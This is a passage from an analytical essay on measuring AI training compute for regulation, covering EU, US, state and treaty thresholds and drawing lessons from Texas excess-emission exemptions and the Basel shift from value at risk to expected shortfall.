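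The Commission accepts any method of estimation if the developer judges the result to be accurate within 30 percent, and it expects the developer to document its assumptions. With that margin, Model H's true utilisation could be anywhere from 35 to 65 percent. A developer whose best estimate is 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, does not have to notify anyone, although the true total could be almost 1.3 × 10^25. The difference is about nine-tenths of the compute used to pretrain V3. But the margin stays at 30 percent however large the cluster is, whereas the compute that fits into the carriers' 36 free hours grows with the cluster.

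### What the sum includes

For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission wants developers to count, as a general rule, all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes the compute used to generate training material with another model, unless that material is publicly available. If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute used to generate all 100.

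Developers can leave out evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They can also leave out experiments that improve the model only through what people learn from them, including failed attempts at generating data. They can also exclude the training of a reward model, which scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning, and calculations that the chips repeat to save memory.

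These exclusions depend on what the compute was for, so someone has to classify it by purpose. Denain and Wu's figures suggest that final training runs use less than half of research compute, and a developer has some freedom to decide which of its other work contributed to a particular model.

The most important exclusion is probably the training of a "teacher" model. In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. DistilBERT is too small and too old to show that this ratio holds for frontier models, but if it did, a company could distil a model trained with 10^26 FLOP into one that took 3 × 10^24, well below the EU threshold.

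The teacher model would have to pass the threshold test on its own if the company offered it in the EU. The guidelines also count a model as on the market if the company uses it internally for something essential to a product or service, so keeping the teacher in-house may not exempt it.

### Two weeks' notice

A developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP of training compute or learning that it will. Large runs require the developer to reserve chips in advance, so the Commission expects an estimate before pretraining starts. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer has to keep monitoring the total for as long as the model exists. Later training by the same developer counts toward the same model, so DeepSeek would add R1's training compute to V3's.

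The notice gives the total to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describes how the developer estimated it. It does not have to include a schedule or a log.

Two weeks is short compared with the roughly three months OpenAI spent training GPT-4, but long compared with the six hours in which Colossus 2 could pass the threshold. A company could decide on such a run on Monday, finish it on Tuesday and still meet the deadline. The developer has to notify the Commission but does not need its permission to proceed. It can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

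The Commission has other powers that make it less dependent on the total. It can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds. It can also request information, which could presumably include the log behind a reported figure. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Modified models

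When one company modifies another's model, the European Commission normally treats the second company as the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The limit is relative because training on the same amount of additional data takes more compute in a larger model. The Commission said in 2025 that few modifications were likely to reach the limit.

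The one-third rule would not have applied to R1, because DeepSeek also developed V3. But another company could have trained V3 to get a similar jump in reasoning ability without becoming the provider of a new model. The reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took less than 1 percent of V3's pretraining compute, and the threshold would have been a third, or about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

Another company could use 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, sixteen times the systemic-risk threshold, to modify a model that took as much compute as Grok 4 and remain below the limit of a third of the original's compute. If the company did not know the original's compute and could not estimate it, a fallback limit would apply. For a systemic-risk model, the fallback is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about a fiftieth of what the company could use if it knew the original's compute.

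### Two other ways to count

Two other publications proposed rules for calculating the same total before the Commission finished its guidelines. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, recommends a fairly narrow count, while *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* recommends a much wider one.

| Item | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* |
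|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations repeated to save memory | Leave out | Leave out | Count |
| Discarded versions of a model | Leave out if only people learn from them | Leave out | Count |
| Training a private teacher model | Leave out | Leave out | Count |
| Accuracy | Within 30 percent | Simplifications may change the total by less than 5 percent | Reasonable estimates, with reasons |

The choice in the first row can determine whether a model passes a threshold. Training usually takes six operations per parameter per token, two to run the model forward and four to work out how to change it. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass to save memory, the total rises to eight. A run that counts as 8 × 10^24 FLOP without the repeated work then counts as 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP with it. A developer that starts from GPU-hours must also use a utilisation figure that excludes the repeated work, or the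 two methods in the EU guidelines will give different results.

The Frontier Model Forum reasons that discarded versions contribute nothing explicit to the final model. For Olmo 3's four parallel 36-hour trials on 256 chips each, the Forum's method would count about 9,200 GPU-hours if the developers kept only one result, while the wider method would count about 36,900. Producing the final model took only the smaller amount, but the developers needed the other three trials to find out which result to keep.

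*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* argues that narrow rules encourage developers to move work into uncounted categories. Its main example is DeepSeek's V3, which learned partly from an R1 model. The widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 leaves out R1's training, which the paper says made the project look far cheaper than it was. Figures DeepSeek published later weaken this example, since R1's training would have added only about 5 percent to the GPU-hours. The loophole is more serious when the teacher model is much larger than the student.

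*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* credited a draft of the EU guidelines with counting teacher models, but the final version leaves out the compute used to train them. When a developer builds on someone else's published weights (the numbers set during training), the Commission includes the compute that produced those weights, but the paper leaves it out because anyone can already use the open model. The paper suggests an exception for models that the developer itself released in the previous six months or so, since a company could otherwise publish a half-finished model and restart the count from zero.

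The paper also proposes exempting work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, if the developer can justify the exemption to an auditor. It recommends separate thresholds for cost and compute, because a developer could stay below a single threshold by shifting between human-written training data, which is expensive but takes no compute, and machine-written data, which is cheap but takes a lot of compute.

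Under the Forum's brief, a developer that makes several versions of one base model that all exceed a threshold should also report only the best of them in each six-month period, which reduces paperwork. The carriers' rule, by contrast, discards the highest readings.

None of these choices about the total would make a short reasoning stage stand out. Epoch AI thinks that if OpenAI had put o1's extra compute into pretraining GPT-4o further, the scores would barely have changed. A single total counts both uses equally. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* comes closest to solving this by asking for an itemised report that lists the purpose and compute of each activity. R1's training would get its own line, however small. The paper acknowledges that such reports would take more work and could expose sensitive information. Its suggested items don't include dates.

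### The US proposal to count capacity

In September 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* proposed requiring US companies to notify the department of any training run above 10^26 operations. They would also have had to report acquiring or building any cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second, if links faster than 300 Gbit/s connected its machines.

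Companies would have reported every quarter and included their plans for the next six months. A report due on 15 April, for example, would have covered activities planned up to 15 October. The department would then have sent questions about matters such as security and test results, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The notice in the Federal Register (2024) estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds, and that all the reports together would take about 5,000 hours of work a year.

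Theoretical capacity is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak rate. The calculation includes neither time nor utilisation, so there are no samples to discard or peaks to smooth. An owner who runs the chips slowly, or switches them off for most of the month, still has the same capacity. To report a lower figure, the owner has to remove chips or break the fast links between them. The proposal counted machines as one cluster even if they were connected only through other machines, but it would have counted two halves joined by slower links as two clusters.

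The definition excluded sparsity, a way of skipping zeros that doubles a chip's advertised speed, but it did not specify the number of bits. Reaching the threshold of 10^20 operations per second takes about 101,000 H100 chips at 16 bits, but only about 50,500 at 8 bits. Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100s in the month of the proposal, so it would have been just below the threshold at 16 bits and at nearly twice the threshold at 8 bits.

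Outsiders can also check capacity more easily than use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s. This rests on a single study, in which a classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would be far above that size, although the paper does not rule out that a determined owner could hide one.

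But capacity doesn't show how a cluster is used. A cluster at the US threshold could perform 10^26 operations in 29 days at 40 percent utilisation, enough to train a model that passes the first trigger. It could also answer customers' questions all year or stand idle, and its reported capacity would be the same. The department would have learned of a large training run only from the first trigger.

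That trigger applied to a single training run, while the EU adds up all the compute that goes into a model. A developer might have argued that 9 × 10^25 operations of pretraining and 2 × 10^25 of later reinforcement learning were separate runs, both below the threshold, whereas the EU would count 1.1 × 10^26 in total. And if a company planned and finished a run between two quarterly reporting dates, the department could have learned of it as much as three months later.

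The proposed rule rested on an executive order from October 2023. The department sent developers one mandatory survey in January 2024, but quarterly reporting under the rule never began. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, while the rule was still a draft, and the department does not appear to have finalised it since. Ansari thinks the order at least showed that governments can run a compute-reporting system, though nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if a company tried to mislead.

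### State laws and the bills in Congress

State law still uses the 10^26 threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, a cumulative total like the EU's. New York's governor signed an amended version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amended act closely tracks California's law in many respects, and Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* gives its effective date as 1 January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI.

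These laws use compute mainly to help determine who is covered. Covered developers must report safety incidents and publish how they manage risks, but they do not have to submit regular compute figures.

New York has also reduced the role of compute. The original RAISE Act used it to identify "large" developers, which have the most duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amended law instead uses revenue, with California's threshold of $500 million in the previous calendar year. A revenue test spares small firms and is easy to audit. But a new company with billions from investors and few customers could train a very large model and still have only the lighter duties.

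Congress has not passed a comparable law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills under discussion on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, from July, set duties by the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

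If one of these bills passed, the regulator would have evidence about what a model can do and would depend less on compute as a stand-in. It would still need a way to find the models to test.

### Treaty proposals that cap the rate

Some proposals for international agreements limit the speed of computing as well as the total. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set thresholds: those by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Scher and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre, all from 2025.

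| Proposal | Ban above (FLOP) | Ban above (FLOP/s) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None | None | None |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | None | 10^22 | 16 H100 chips |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^19 | 10^25 | 10^17 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^20 | 10^25 | 10^18 |

Scher and colleagues propose a separate ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP, the only fixed post-training limit in the four proposals. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning would have been well below that limit, but V3's pretraining would have exceeded the threshold of their general ban.

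A cap on the rate sets a minimum time for reaching the cap on the total. A system running at the maximum rate would need 10^7 seconds, or 116 days, to perform 10^27 operations under Aguirre's limits, and more than three years under those of Miotti and colleagues. Inspectors would therefore have months or years to notice a run heading for the limit. A rate cap also applies to inference, which totals of training compute leave out.

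The cap provides this time only if it applies at every moment. Colossus 2's peak rate is about eleven times Aguirre's limit. If an agreement judged compliance by a monthly P95, the owner could run the site at full speed for 36 hours each month and still comply by keeping it within the limit for the rest.

The lower limits would be hard to enforce from outside. At 16 bits, the rate cap of 10^19 FLOP/s corresponds to about 10,000 H100s, roughly the size below which satellites start to miss data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten note that 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container, and the 16 chips at which Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring fit in two ordinary servers. At that scale, an agreement would have to rely on tracking each new chip from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this feasible because so few companies make advanced chips, but tracking new chips would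 not locate those that buyers had already hidden.

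## Pollution limits that excused start-up and breakdown emissions

Compute rules are too new to show what happens when a regulator ignores short peaks. US air regulators have excused some short peaks in pollution since the 1970s. Texas has logged these episodes in detail since the early 2000s, which has let researchers estimate the harm.

### How the exemption worked

Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets standards for air quality, and each state writes a plan to meet them. The state also gives each large plant a permit that limits its emissions, usually in pounds per hour. In the 1970s, EPA decided that a new plant did not violate federal limits if it exceeded them while starting up, shutting down or malfunctioning. For as long as the episode lasted, the operator had only a general duty to keep emissions as low as practicable. Many state plans contained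 similar exemptions.

*The health consequences of excess emissions* (Hollingsworth, Konisky and Zirogiannis, 2021) gives the example of a plant that is allowed to release 300 pounds of sulphur dioxide an hour but releases 1,000 pounds in one hour. Normally, the extra 700 pounds would violate the plant's limit, but an automatic exemption would excuse all of it if it were released during a breakdown.

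Regulators had a technical reason for excusing these emissions. Zirogiannis, Hollingsworth and Konisky (2018) explain in *Understanding Excess Emissions from Industrial Facilities* that pollution controls need a constant high temperature, so they work poorly while a plant is warming up or cooling down. If a control device breaks, emissions rise until someone repairs it. EPA did not at first regard these periods as normal operation, and the federal code (eCFR) still excludes them from the "representative conditions" for testing a plant. Carriers, by contrast, forgive peaks because their customers' peaks seldom coincide.

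The exemptions also saved state agencies from having to decide which breakdowns an operator could have prevented, which is hard to tell. Hollingsworth and colleagues call the exemptions an "administrative shortcut." A percentile would similarly save a compute regulator from having to find out what caused each peak.

In 1977 EPA told states that their plans could not include automatic exemptions, but it did not make enforcement a priority. In the early 1980s it added that operators had to stay within their limits during planned start-ups and maintenance because these were predictable. Many states kept their exemptions anyway.

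### What the Texas log showed

Since the early 2000s, Texas plants have had to report a release above their permitted level within 24 hours, and the state publishes the report. They then have two weeks to correct it. Large plants also report their yearly totals, with routine and excess emissions listed separately. Zirogiannis and colleagues used these totals for 2004 to 2015:

| Pollutant | Excess emissions (tons) | As a share of routine emissions |
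|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide | 123,823 | 1.8 percent |
| Volatile organic compounds | 104,202 | 7.5 percent |
| Carbon monoxide | 89,202 | 2.0 percent |
| Fine particles | 6,070 | 1.5 percent |
| Propylene (one of the volatile compounds) | 6,527 | 19.7 percent |

The shares are small for most pollutants, but they vary greatly by industry. At plants that process natural gas liquids, excess sulphur dioxide equaled 58 percent of routine emissions. If all of it was released in the 5 percent of hours with the highest emissions, a 95th-percentile measure would have left out more than a third of the industry's sulphur dioxide.

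Most episodes were tiny. Hollingsworth and colleagues studied 45,231 events from 2002 to early 2017 and found that the largest 5 percent released 78 percent of the excess pollution. P95 would not discard exactly the same releases, because it ignores 5 percent of hours rather than 5 percent of events. But many of the largest releases would fit within the 18 days that an annual P95 ignores, since an event typically lasts between a few hours and several days.

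The log also gives reason to doubt that these episodes were unavoidable. Zirogiannis and colleagues used software to sort the plants' own explanations by topic. Weather accounted for just over 10 percent of the text, while common topics included shutdowns, malfunctions and scheduled maintenance. Only 1.5 percent of events were related to hurricanes. Some malfunctions were surely bad luck, but others came from poor maintenance, and the operators had an interest in how they described the cause.

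Plant operators also estimated their own excess emissions. A 2006 field study of the air over Texas found about ten times as much ethene and propylene as the state's emissions inventory implied. That comparison covers all emissions, not just the excess, but it suggests the reported tonnages could be far too low.

This evidence was available because Texas systematically published excess emissions separately from routine ones. Only two other states, Louisiana and Oklahoma, did the same. If a compute regulator collected only percentiles, nobody could later find out what happened during the discarded hours.

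### Estimating the deaths

Hollingsworth and colleagues first tested whether excess emissions raised levels of ozone, a harmful gas that forms when other pollutants react in sunlight. They compared readings at each air monitor with the excess emissions released within 15 miles, allowing for weather, season and lasting differences between places. Ozone rose on the day of the largest events and the day after, and the effect was gone by the third day. Ozone did not rise beforehand, which is good evidence that the releases caused the increase.

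They then compared each county's excess emissions with monthly deaths among people aged 65 and over, leaving out months with major hurricanes, which can increase both. An extra 100 tons of volatile organic compounds was associated with 5.4 more deaths per 100,000 people aged 85 and over, but there was no clear effect among those aged 65 to 74. Applied to the actual releases, the results imply about 35 extra deaths a year in Texas, or roughly three in every 10,000 deaths among people aged 65 and over.

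The cost is much less certain. Hollingsworth and colleagues value the 35 deaths at about $19 million a year. That figure counts only 31 percent of the years of life lost, because some of these people might have died soon anyway. When they estimated the deaths from the change in ozone instead, the cost was between $13.6 million and $23.8 million, depending on how they measured ozone. A broader model that includes illness, crops and deaths downwind gave $74 million.

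The 2018 study used yet another model, which counts only deaths from fine particles, and estimated a total of $148 million for 2015. That equals about 17 deaths at $8.8 million each. At the same value per death, the 35 deaths in the later study would come to about $308 million. The totals therefore depend as much on how economists value a death as on the pollution.

### The courts and the word "continuous"

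When EPA extended the exemption to hazardous pollutants in 1994, it required each plant to write a plan for keeping emissions down during start-ups and breakdowns, get the state's approval, make the plan public and follow it. Between 2002 and 2006, EPA removed nearly all of these requirements.

In *Sierra Club v. EPA* (2008), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears challenges to national air rules, then struck down the exemption for hazardous pollutants. The Clean Air Act defines an emission standard as a limit that applies "on a continuous basis". Two of the three judges held that the limit could vary, but that some standard strict enough for hazardous pollutants had to apply at all times, and that the general duty to minimise emissions was not strict enough. The third judge thought the challenge had come far too late, since the exemption dated from 1994.

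In 2015 EPA applied similar reasoning to the state plans and told 35 states and the District of Columbia to remove provisions that excused excess emissions. Some provisions exempted the emissions automatically, and others let a state official decide that no violation had occurred. A third group, called affirmative defences, protected operators that met certain conditions from some or all penalties.

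In *Environ Comm FL Elec Power v. EPA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit set aside much of this demand. State plans must contain emission limitations "as may be necessary or appropriate", and emission limitations must apply continuously. The court held that EPA had not shown that the restrictions in question needed to be emission limitations. It therefore rejected the demand to remove automatic exemptions, officials' discretion to excuse releases, and affirmative defences that worked like exemptions. It upheld the demand to remove affirmative defences that only ruled out particular penalties.

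The judges agreed with EPA that it did not have to prove actual harm before telling a state to fix a serious legal defect in its plan. They did not find the exemptions harmless or lawful, and the Texas estimates did not decide the case.

The court and EPA have since moved further towards allowing the exemptions. In 2025 the same court restored an emergency defence that EPA had removed from federal operating-permit rules two years earlier, and the National Law Review describes the EPA rule that puts it back. EPA's *Partial Withdrawals of Findings of Failure to Submit State Implementation Plan* (2026), signed on 9 June, withdraws some or all of the outstanding demands on six state and local agencies. According to Harvard EELP's *Power Plant Startup, Shutdown, and Malfunction Rule*, a running timeline of the dispute, four agencies still have to revise their plans. So in 2026 a state may be able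 to keep an automatic exemption for common pollutants, although the 2008 ruling on hazardous ones still stands.

### Air standards that trim on purpose

EPA also discards peaks when it judges the air of a whole region, and it has a better reason to do so there. Its daily standard for fine particles uses the 98th percentile. If a monitor has a reading for every day of the year, the agency ignores the seven highest and takes the eighth-highest. It then averages that figure over three years and compares the result with the limit. The ozone standard is similar but uses the fourth-highest day of each year.

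EPA adopted a percentile-based standard for fine particles in 1997 because a percentile is more stable from year to year. An older type of standard allowed about one day a year above the limit, so an unusual spell of still air could decide whether a city passed. The city might then have to change its pollution controls because of weather that was unlikely to return.

Besides the percentile standard, another standard limits the annual average of fine particles, and that average includes the high days that the percentile drops. A region with several weeks of very high pollution could fail both standards. Together, they resemble a compute report that gives both P95 and the total.

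A single plant also has little control over the regional ozone level, which depends on the weather and many other sources. It would struggle to time its releases for the three days a year that the ozone standard excludes. But a large release could fall on those days by chance, and since the resulting ozone lasts only about two days, its whole effect could go uncounted.

### Does the harm follow the peak or the sum?

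Hollingsworth and colleagues compared the effects of average and peak ozone on deaths among the elderly. A 10 percent rise in a month's average ozone increased these deaths by 3.9 percent, while a 10 percent rise on the month's worst day increased them by around 3 percent. The rise in the average, which means more ozone over the month as a whole, had the larger effect. Both measures cover a single month, so the comparison does not show the effects of years of exposure.

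If harm mostly follows long exposure, a regulator can ignore a few peaks as long as they add little to the total. Suppose that peaks fill the 5 percent of hours that P95 discards, and that emissions then run at r times the ordinary rate. The discarded share of the total is

0.05r ÷ (0.95 + 0.05r).

The rule discards 17 percent of the total if emissions in the discarded periods run at four times the ordinary rate, and half if they run at 19 times. In Texas, excess emissions were a small part of the total for most pollutants but a large part at plants that process natural gas liquids. The harm also probably did not require long exposure, because the extra ozone from a large event lasted about two days and the study linked the releases to deaths in the same month.

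Trimming is defensible when harm builds up slowly and the peaks come from something the operator can't influence, such as the weather. If operators cause the peaks, excusing the peaks removes a reason to prevent them. Trimming is also wrong when the peak itself does the harm, whoever caused it. For example, a cloud of toxic gas can injure people within minutes, even if the air is clean for the rest of the year.

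Training compute is like a slow-acting pollutant in one respect, because a model's abilities depend more on total compute than on the rate at any moment. This is a reason to report the total. It would support leaving out the busiest hours only if they contributed little to that total, but at the largest data centres those hours can contain a whole training run.

Developers can also control compute peaks much more easily than chemical plants can control emissions. They schedule their own runs, so a burst of training is more like planned maintenance, which EPA refused to excuse in the 1980s, than a breakdown. A broken filter raises a plant's emissions, but a crashed training run lowers compute use by leaving chips idle, as happened to the developers of Olmo 3, who would have had no unavoidable peaks to excuse.

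The consequences of a training run also last longer than those of a burst of pollution. The extra ozone is gone by the third day, although the deaths it causes are permanent. After a model is trained in 36 hours, its developer can run it for years or copy it to other machines. The comparison fits short inference jobs even less well, because pollution does more damage as the tonnage rises, whereas the consequences of such jobs do not rise in step with the compute they use.

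The closest match to freak weather is a faulty meter or a brief hardware test. A regulator could exclude these case by case, much as Cloudflare leaves attack traffic out of its bills. CustomsMobile's *What happens to the emission limits during periods of startup, shutdown* reproduces a federal rule that allows a similar exclusion for municipal waste incinerators. An operator can leave out at most three hours of data from a start-up, shutdown or malfunction. If the episode lasts longer, the operator cannot discard its data.

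Such a rule would be much stricter than the carriers' 36 hours and would tie each exclusion to a stated cause. But in three hours, at an effective rate of 4.4 × 10^20 FLOP/s, Colossus 2 would still perform about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly half the EU threshold. A developer could also label several parts of one training run as separate tests, so the regulator would have to limit the number of exclusions or add up the compute they contained.

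## Bank capital rules that replaced a percentile with the average beyond it

For years, international rules based the capital that banks held against trading losses on the 99th percentile of their possible losses. In the financial crisis, banks did not have enough capital for their trading losses. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where supervisors from around the world agree on common standards, later decided to replace the percentile because it stays the same however large the losses beyond it are.

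### Value at risk and expected shortfall

A bank that trades shares, bonds and currencies can lose money whenever prices move. It needs capital, meaning its owners' money, to absorb the losses. To work out how much, the bank can use a model to estimate how likely it is to lose various amounts over a period such as ten days. Its value at risk (VaR) at 99 percent is the loss that it should exceed no more than 1 percent of the time. If L is the loss and p is the chosen level, then

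VaR_p(L) = the smallest x for which P(L ≤ x) ≥ p.

Expected shortfall (ES) is the average of the VaR figures at every level from p upwards:

ES_p(L) = 1/(1 − p) × ∫ VaR_u(L) du, with u running from p to 1.

With 1,000 equally likely outcomes, the 99 percent VaR is the 11th-worst loss, and the 97.5 percent ES is the average of the 25 worst. Like VaR, the carriers' P95 is a percentile, but it describes past traffic instead of possible losses.

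Suppose a trader makes a bet that earns $1 million with a probability of 99.3 percent and loses $500 million with a probability of 0.7 percent. Because the disaster is rarer than one in a hundred, the 99 percent VaR is not a loss at all but a gain of $1 million. The 97.5 percent ES is

(0.7 × 500 − 1.8 × 1) ÷ 2.5 ≈ $139 million.

If the possible loss were $5 billion, VaR would stay the same and ES would rise to about $1.4 billion. A bank required to hold capital only against its VaR can therefore take this bet without setting aside any capital for it. The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012) proposed moving to ES to capture such "tail risk". A second consultation under the same title (2013) says that the old method had encouraged banks to take on this risk.

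The Committee also lowered the level from 99 to 97.5 percent because it judged that ES at 97.5 percent captures broadly as much risk as VaR at 99 percent. For normally distributed losses, the two are almost identical, at 2.34 and 2.33 standard deviations, but they differ more when extreme losses are more common. For a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard model of such losses, ES at 97.5 percent is 11 percent higher than VaR at 99 percent.

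The Basel Committee adopted the change from value at risk (VaR) to expected shortfall (ES) in January 2016 and kept it in the revised standard of 2019. Under the Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank that uses its own models must calculate ES every day, as if markets were going through the worst 12 months for its portfolio since at least 2007. The bank must still use VaR for the risk that a borrower defaults.

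### Adoption by 2026

The Basel Committee's standards take effect only when its members write them into their own rules, and members have been slow to do so for the market-risk standard, which contains the move to ES. The Committee reported that at the end of September 2025 the market-risk rules were in effect in nearly 40 percent of 27 jurisdictions, compared with around 80 percent of member jurisdictions for the revised credit-risk rules.

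The EU was due to apply the market-risk rules in full from January 2027, but on 4 June 2026 the European Commission adopted a measure that softens them until the end of 2029. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026) explains that the Commission did not want European banks to be at a disadvantage before the United States and Britain had settled their own rules. According to MLex's *Bank-specific multiplier to offset Basel III rules put forward by EU Commission* (2026), banks could use a multiplier to cancel out increases in their capital requirements. The European Parliament and the member states had up to six months to object. The permanent reforms were still unsettled on 3 December, when Wilkes's *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (2026) reported the Commission's likely changes.

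Britain issued its final rules in January 2026 and US regulators published proposals in March, according to Forvis Mazars' *Basel III*. The US proposals set no deadline (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*).

Even where the rules are in force, a bank can use the standardised approach, in which regulators set the weights for each type of investment, instead of modelling its own ES. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reports that BMO and UBS both chose this option. *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that risk managers expect reform to increase the use of internal models only slightly. Banks and regulators therefore have little practical experience of ES as a regulatory figure, and the case for using it on compute rests mostly on the mathematics.

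### The average beyond P95 in a compute log

Sort a 30-day month's 8,640 samples from highest to lowest and call them x₁, x₂ and so on. Then

P95 = x₄₃₃

ES = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₄₃₂) ÷ 432.

So ES is the average of the 432 readings that P95 discards. The table compares ES and P95 with the mean and the maximum. Outside the burst, the cluster always runs at a rate of 1.

| Burst | P95 | Mean | ES | Maximum |
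|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 36 hours at 10 | 1 | 1.45 | 10 | 10 |
| 36 hours at 100 | 1 | 5.95 | 100 | 100 |
| 18 hours at 19 | 1 | 1.45 | 10 | 19 |
| 72 hours at 10 | 10 | 1.9 | 10 | 10 |

When the burst rises from 10 to 100, ES and the maximum rise tenfold, the mean roughly quadruples and P95 stays at 1. Unlike the maximum, ES also depends on how long a short burst lasts. If the burst at 10 lasted only five minutes, the maximum would still be 10, but ES would be 1.02.

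ES also gives the amount of compute that P95 leaves out:

uncounted compute = ES × 129,600 s.

A regulator who receives ES in FLOP/s can thus work out how many operations the cluster performed in its busiest 36 hours, without seeing the log. In the earlier example, P95 did not change when Colossus 2 switched from generating answers to pretraining for 36 hours, but ES would have quadrupled to 4.4 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Multiplying that by the 129,600 seconds in 36 hours gives the 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP of the pretraining run.

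This works only if the log records operations. If it records busy chips, ES misses the switch too.

A bank has to look for its worst 12 months when it sets its stress period. As a further change, a compute rule could similarly use the busiest 30 consecutive days instead of a calendar month. A developer could then no longer hide a 72-hour run by spreading it across the end of a month and using both months' allowances. All 864 samples would fall within one 30-day window, so even P95 would show the run.

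### Why percentiles do not add up

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that a measure of risk should have. One of them is subadditivity, which means that combining two portfolios should not create extra risk. For a measure ρ and portfolios A and B,

ρ(A + B) ≤ ρ(A) + ρ(B).

VaR can break this rule. If a bank makes two independent bets like the trader's, the chance that at least one loses is 1 − 0.993², or about 1.4 percent. That is more than 1 percent, so the 99 percent VaR of the pair is a loss of $499 million, even though the VaR of each bet alone is a gain of $1 million. ES does not break the rule. For the pair it is $279 million, twice the figure for one bet.

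The same thing can happen with compute. Suppose a developer has two sites that are idle except for bursts at a rate of 10. Each site bursts in 3 percent of the month's samples, or about 21.6 hours, and the bursts never overlap. The combined log is at 10 in 6 percent of the samples, which is too many for P95 to leave out:

| Figure | Site A | Site B | Sum of the two | Combined log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
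| P95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| ES | 6 | 6 | 12 | 10 |
| Maximum | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Mean | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If each site had the effective rate of Colossus 2, the developer could perform 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP at one site, then move the partly trained model to the other and perform the same amount there. The reported P95 would be zero at both sites.

The sum of the two sites' percentiles can also be too high. If each site burst in a different 6 percent of the samples, each would report 10, for a sum of 20, although the combined rate would never exceed 10. Without the logs, a regulator could not tell whether the sum was too high or too low. In their study of carrier billing, Raja and colleagues treat it as trivial that customers' percentiles add up to at least the percentile of their combined traffic. The two idle sites are a counterexample, so this is not true in general, although it may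 hold for particular traffic.

The sum of separate ES figures can be too high, as in the table, but never too low. The Basel Committee uses this property by requiring a bank to calculate ES once for all its risks together and once for each broad class, such as interest rates or shares, with the other risks held constant. The bank then averages the combined figure and the sum of the separate ones. The Committee does not fully trust the combined figure, because it depends on the bank's assumption that losses in different markets will not coincide, and in a crisis they often do.

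A compute regulator does not need that compromise, because it can check in the logs whether the bursts coincided. Someone has to add the sites' readings for each interval before calculating P95, ES or the maximum. Only totals and means can be calculated for each site and added afterwards. The meters must therefore use the same units and five-minute intervals. If a developer rents from several cloud companies, none of them can calculate the combined figure alone, so the developer or the regulator has to collect all the logs.

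### Checking the figure against outcomes

The best-known objection to ES is that it is harder to check. To test a VaR model, a supervisor counts the days on which the bank lost more than the model's figure. At 99 percent, an accurate model should have two or three such exceptions in 250 trading days. The backtesting chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* turns the count into a multiplier on the bank's capital requirement:

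| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 |
| 5 to 9 | Amber | 1.70 to 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 |

In the red zone, the supervisor can also forbid the bank to use the model. No equally simple count works for expected shortfall, because it depends on the size of the largest losses as well as how often they occur.

Statisticians put the objection in terms of scoring. A figure is "elicitable" if there is a scoring rule under which the true value gets the best expected score. The mean is elicitable, because it minimises the expected squared error. For a 95th percentile, one can score a forecast v against an outcome x as follows:

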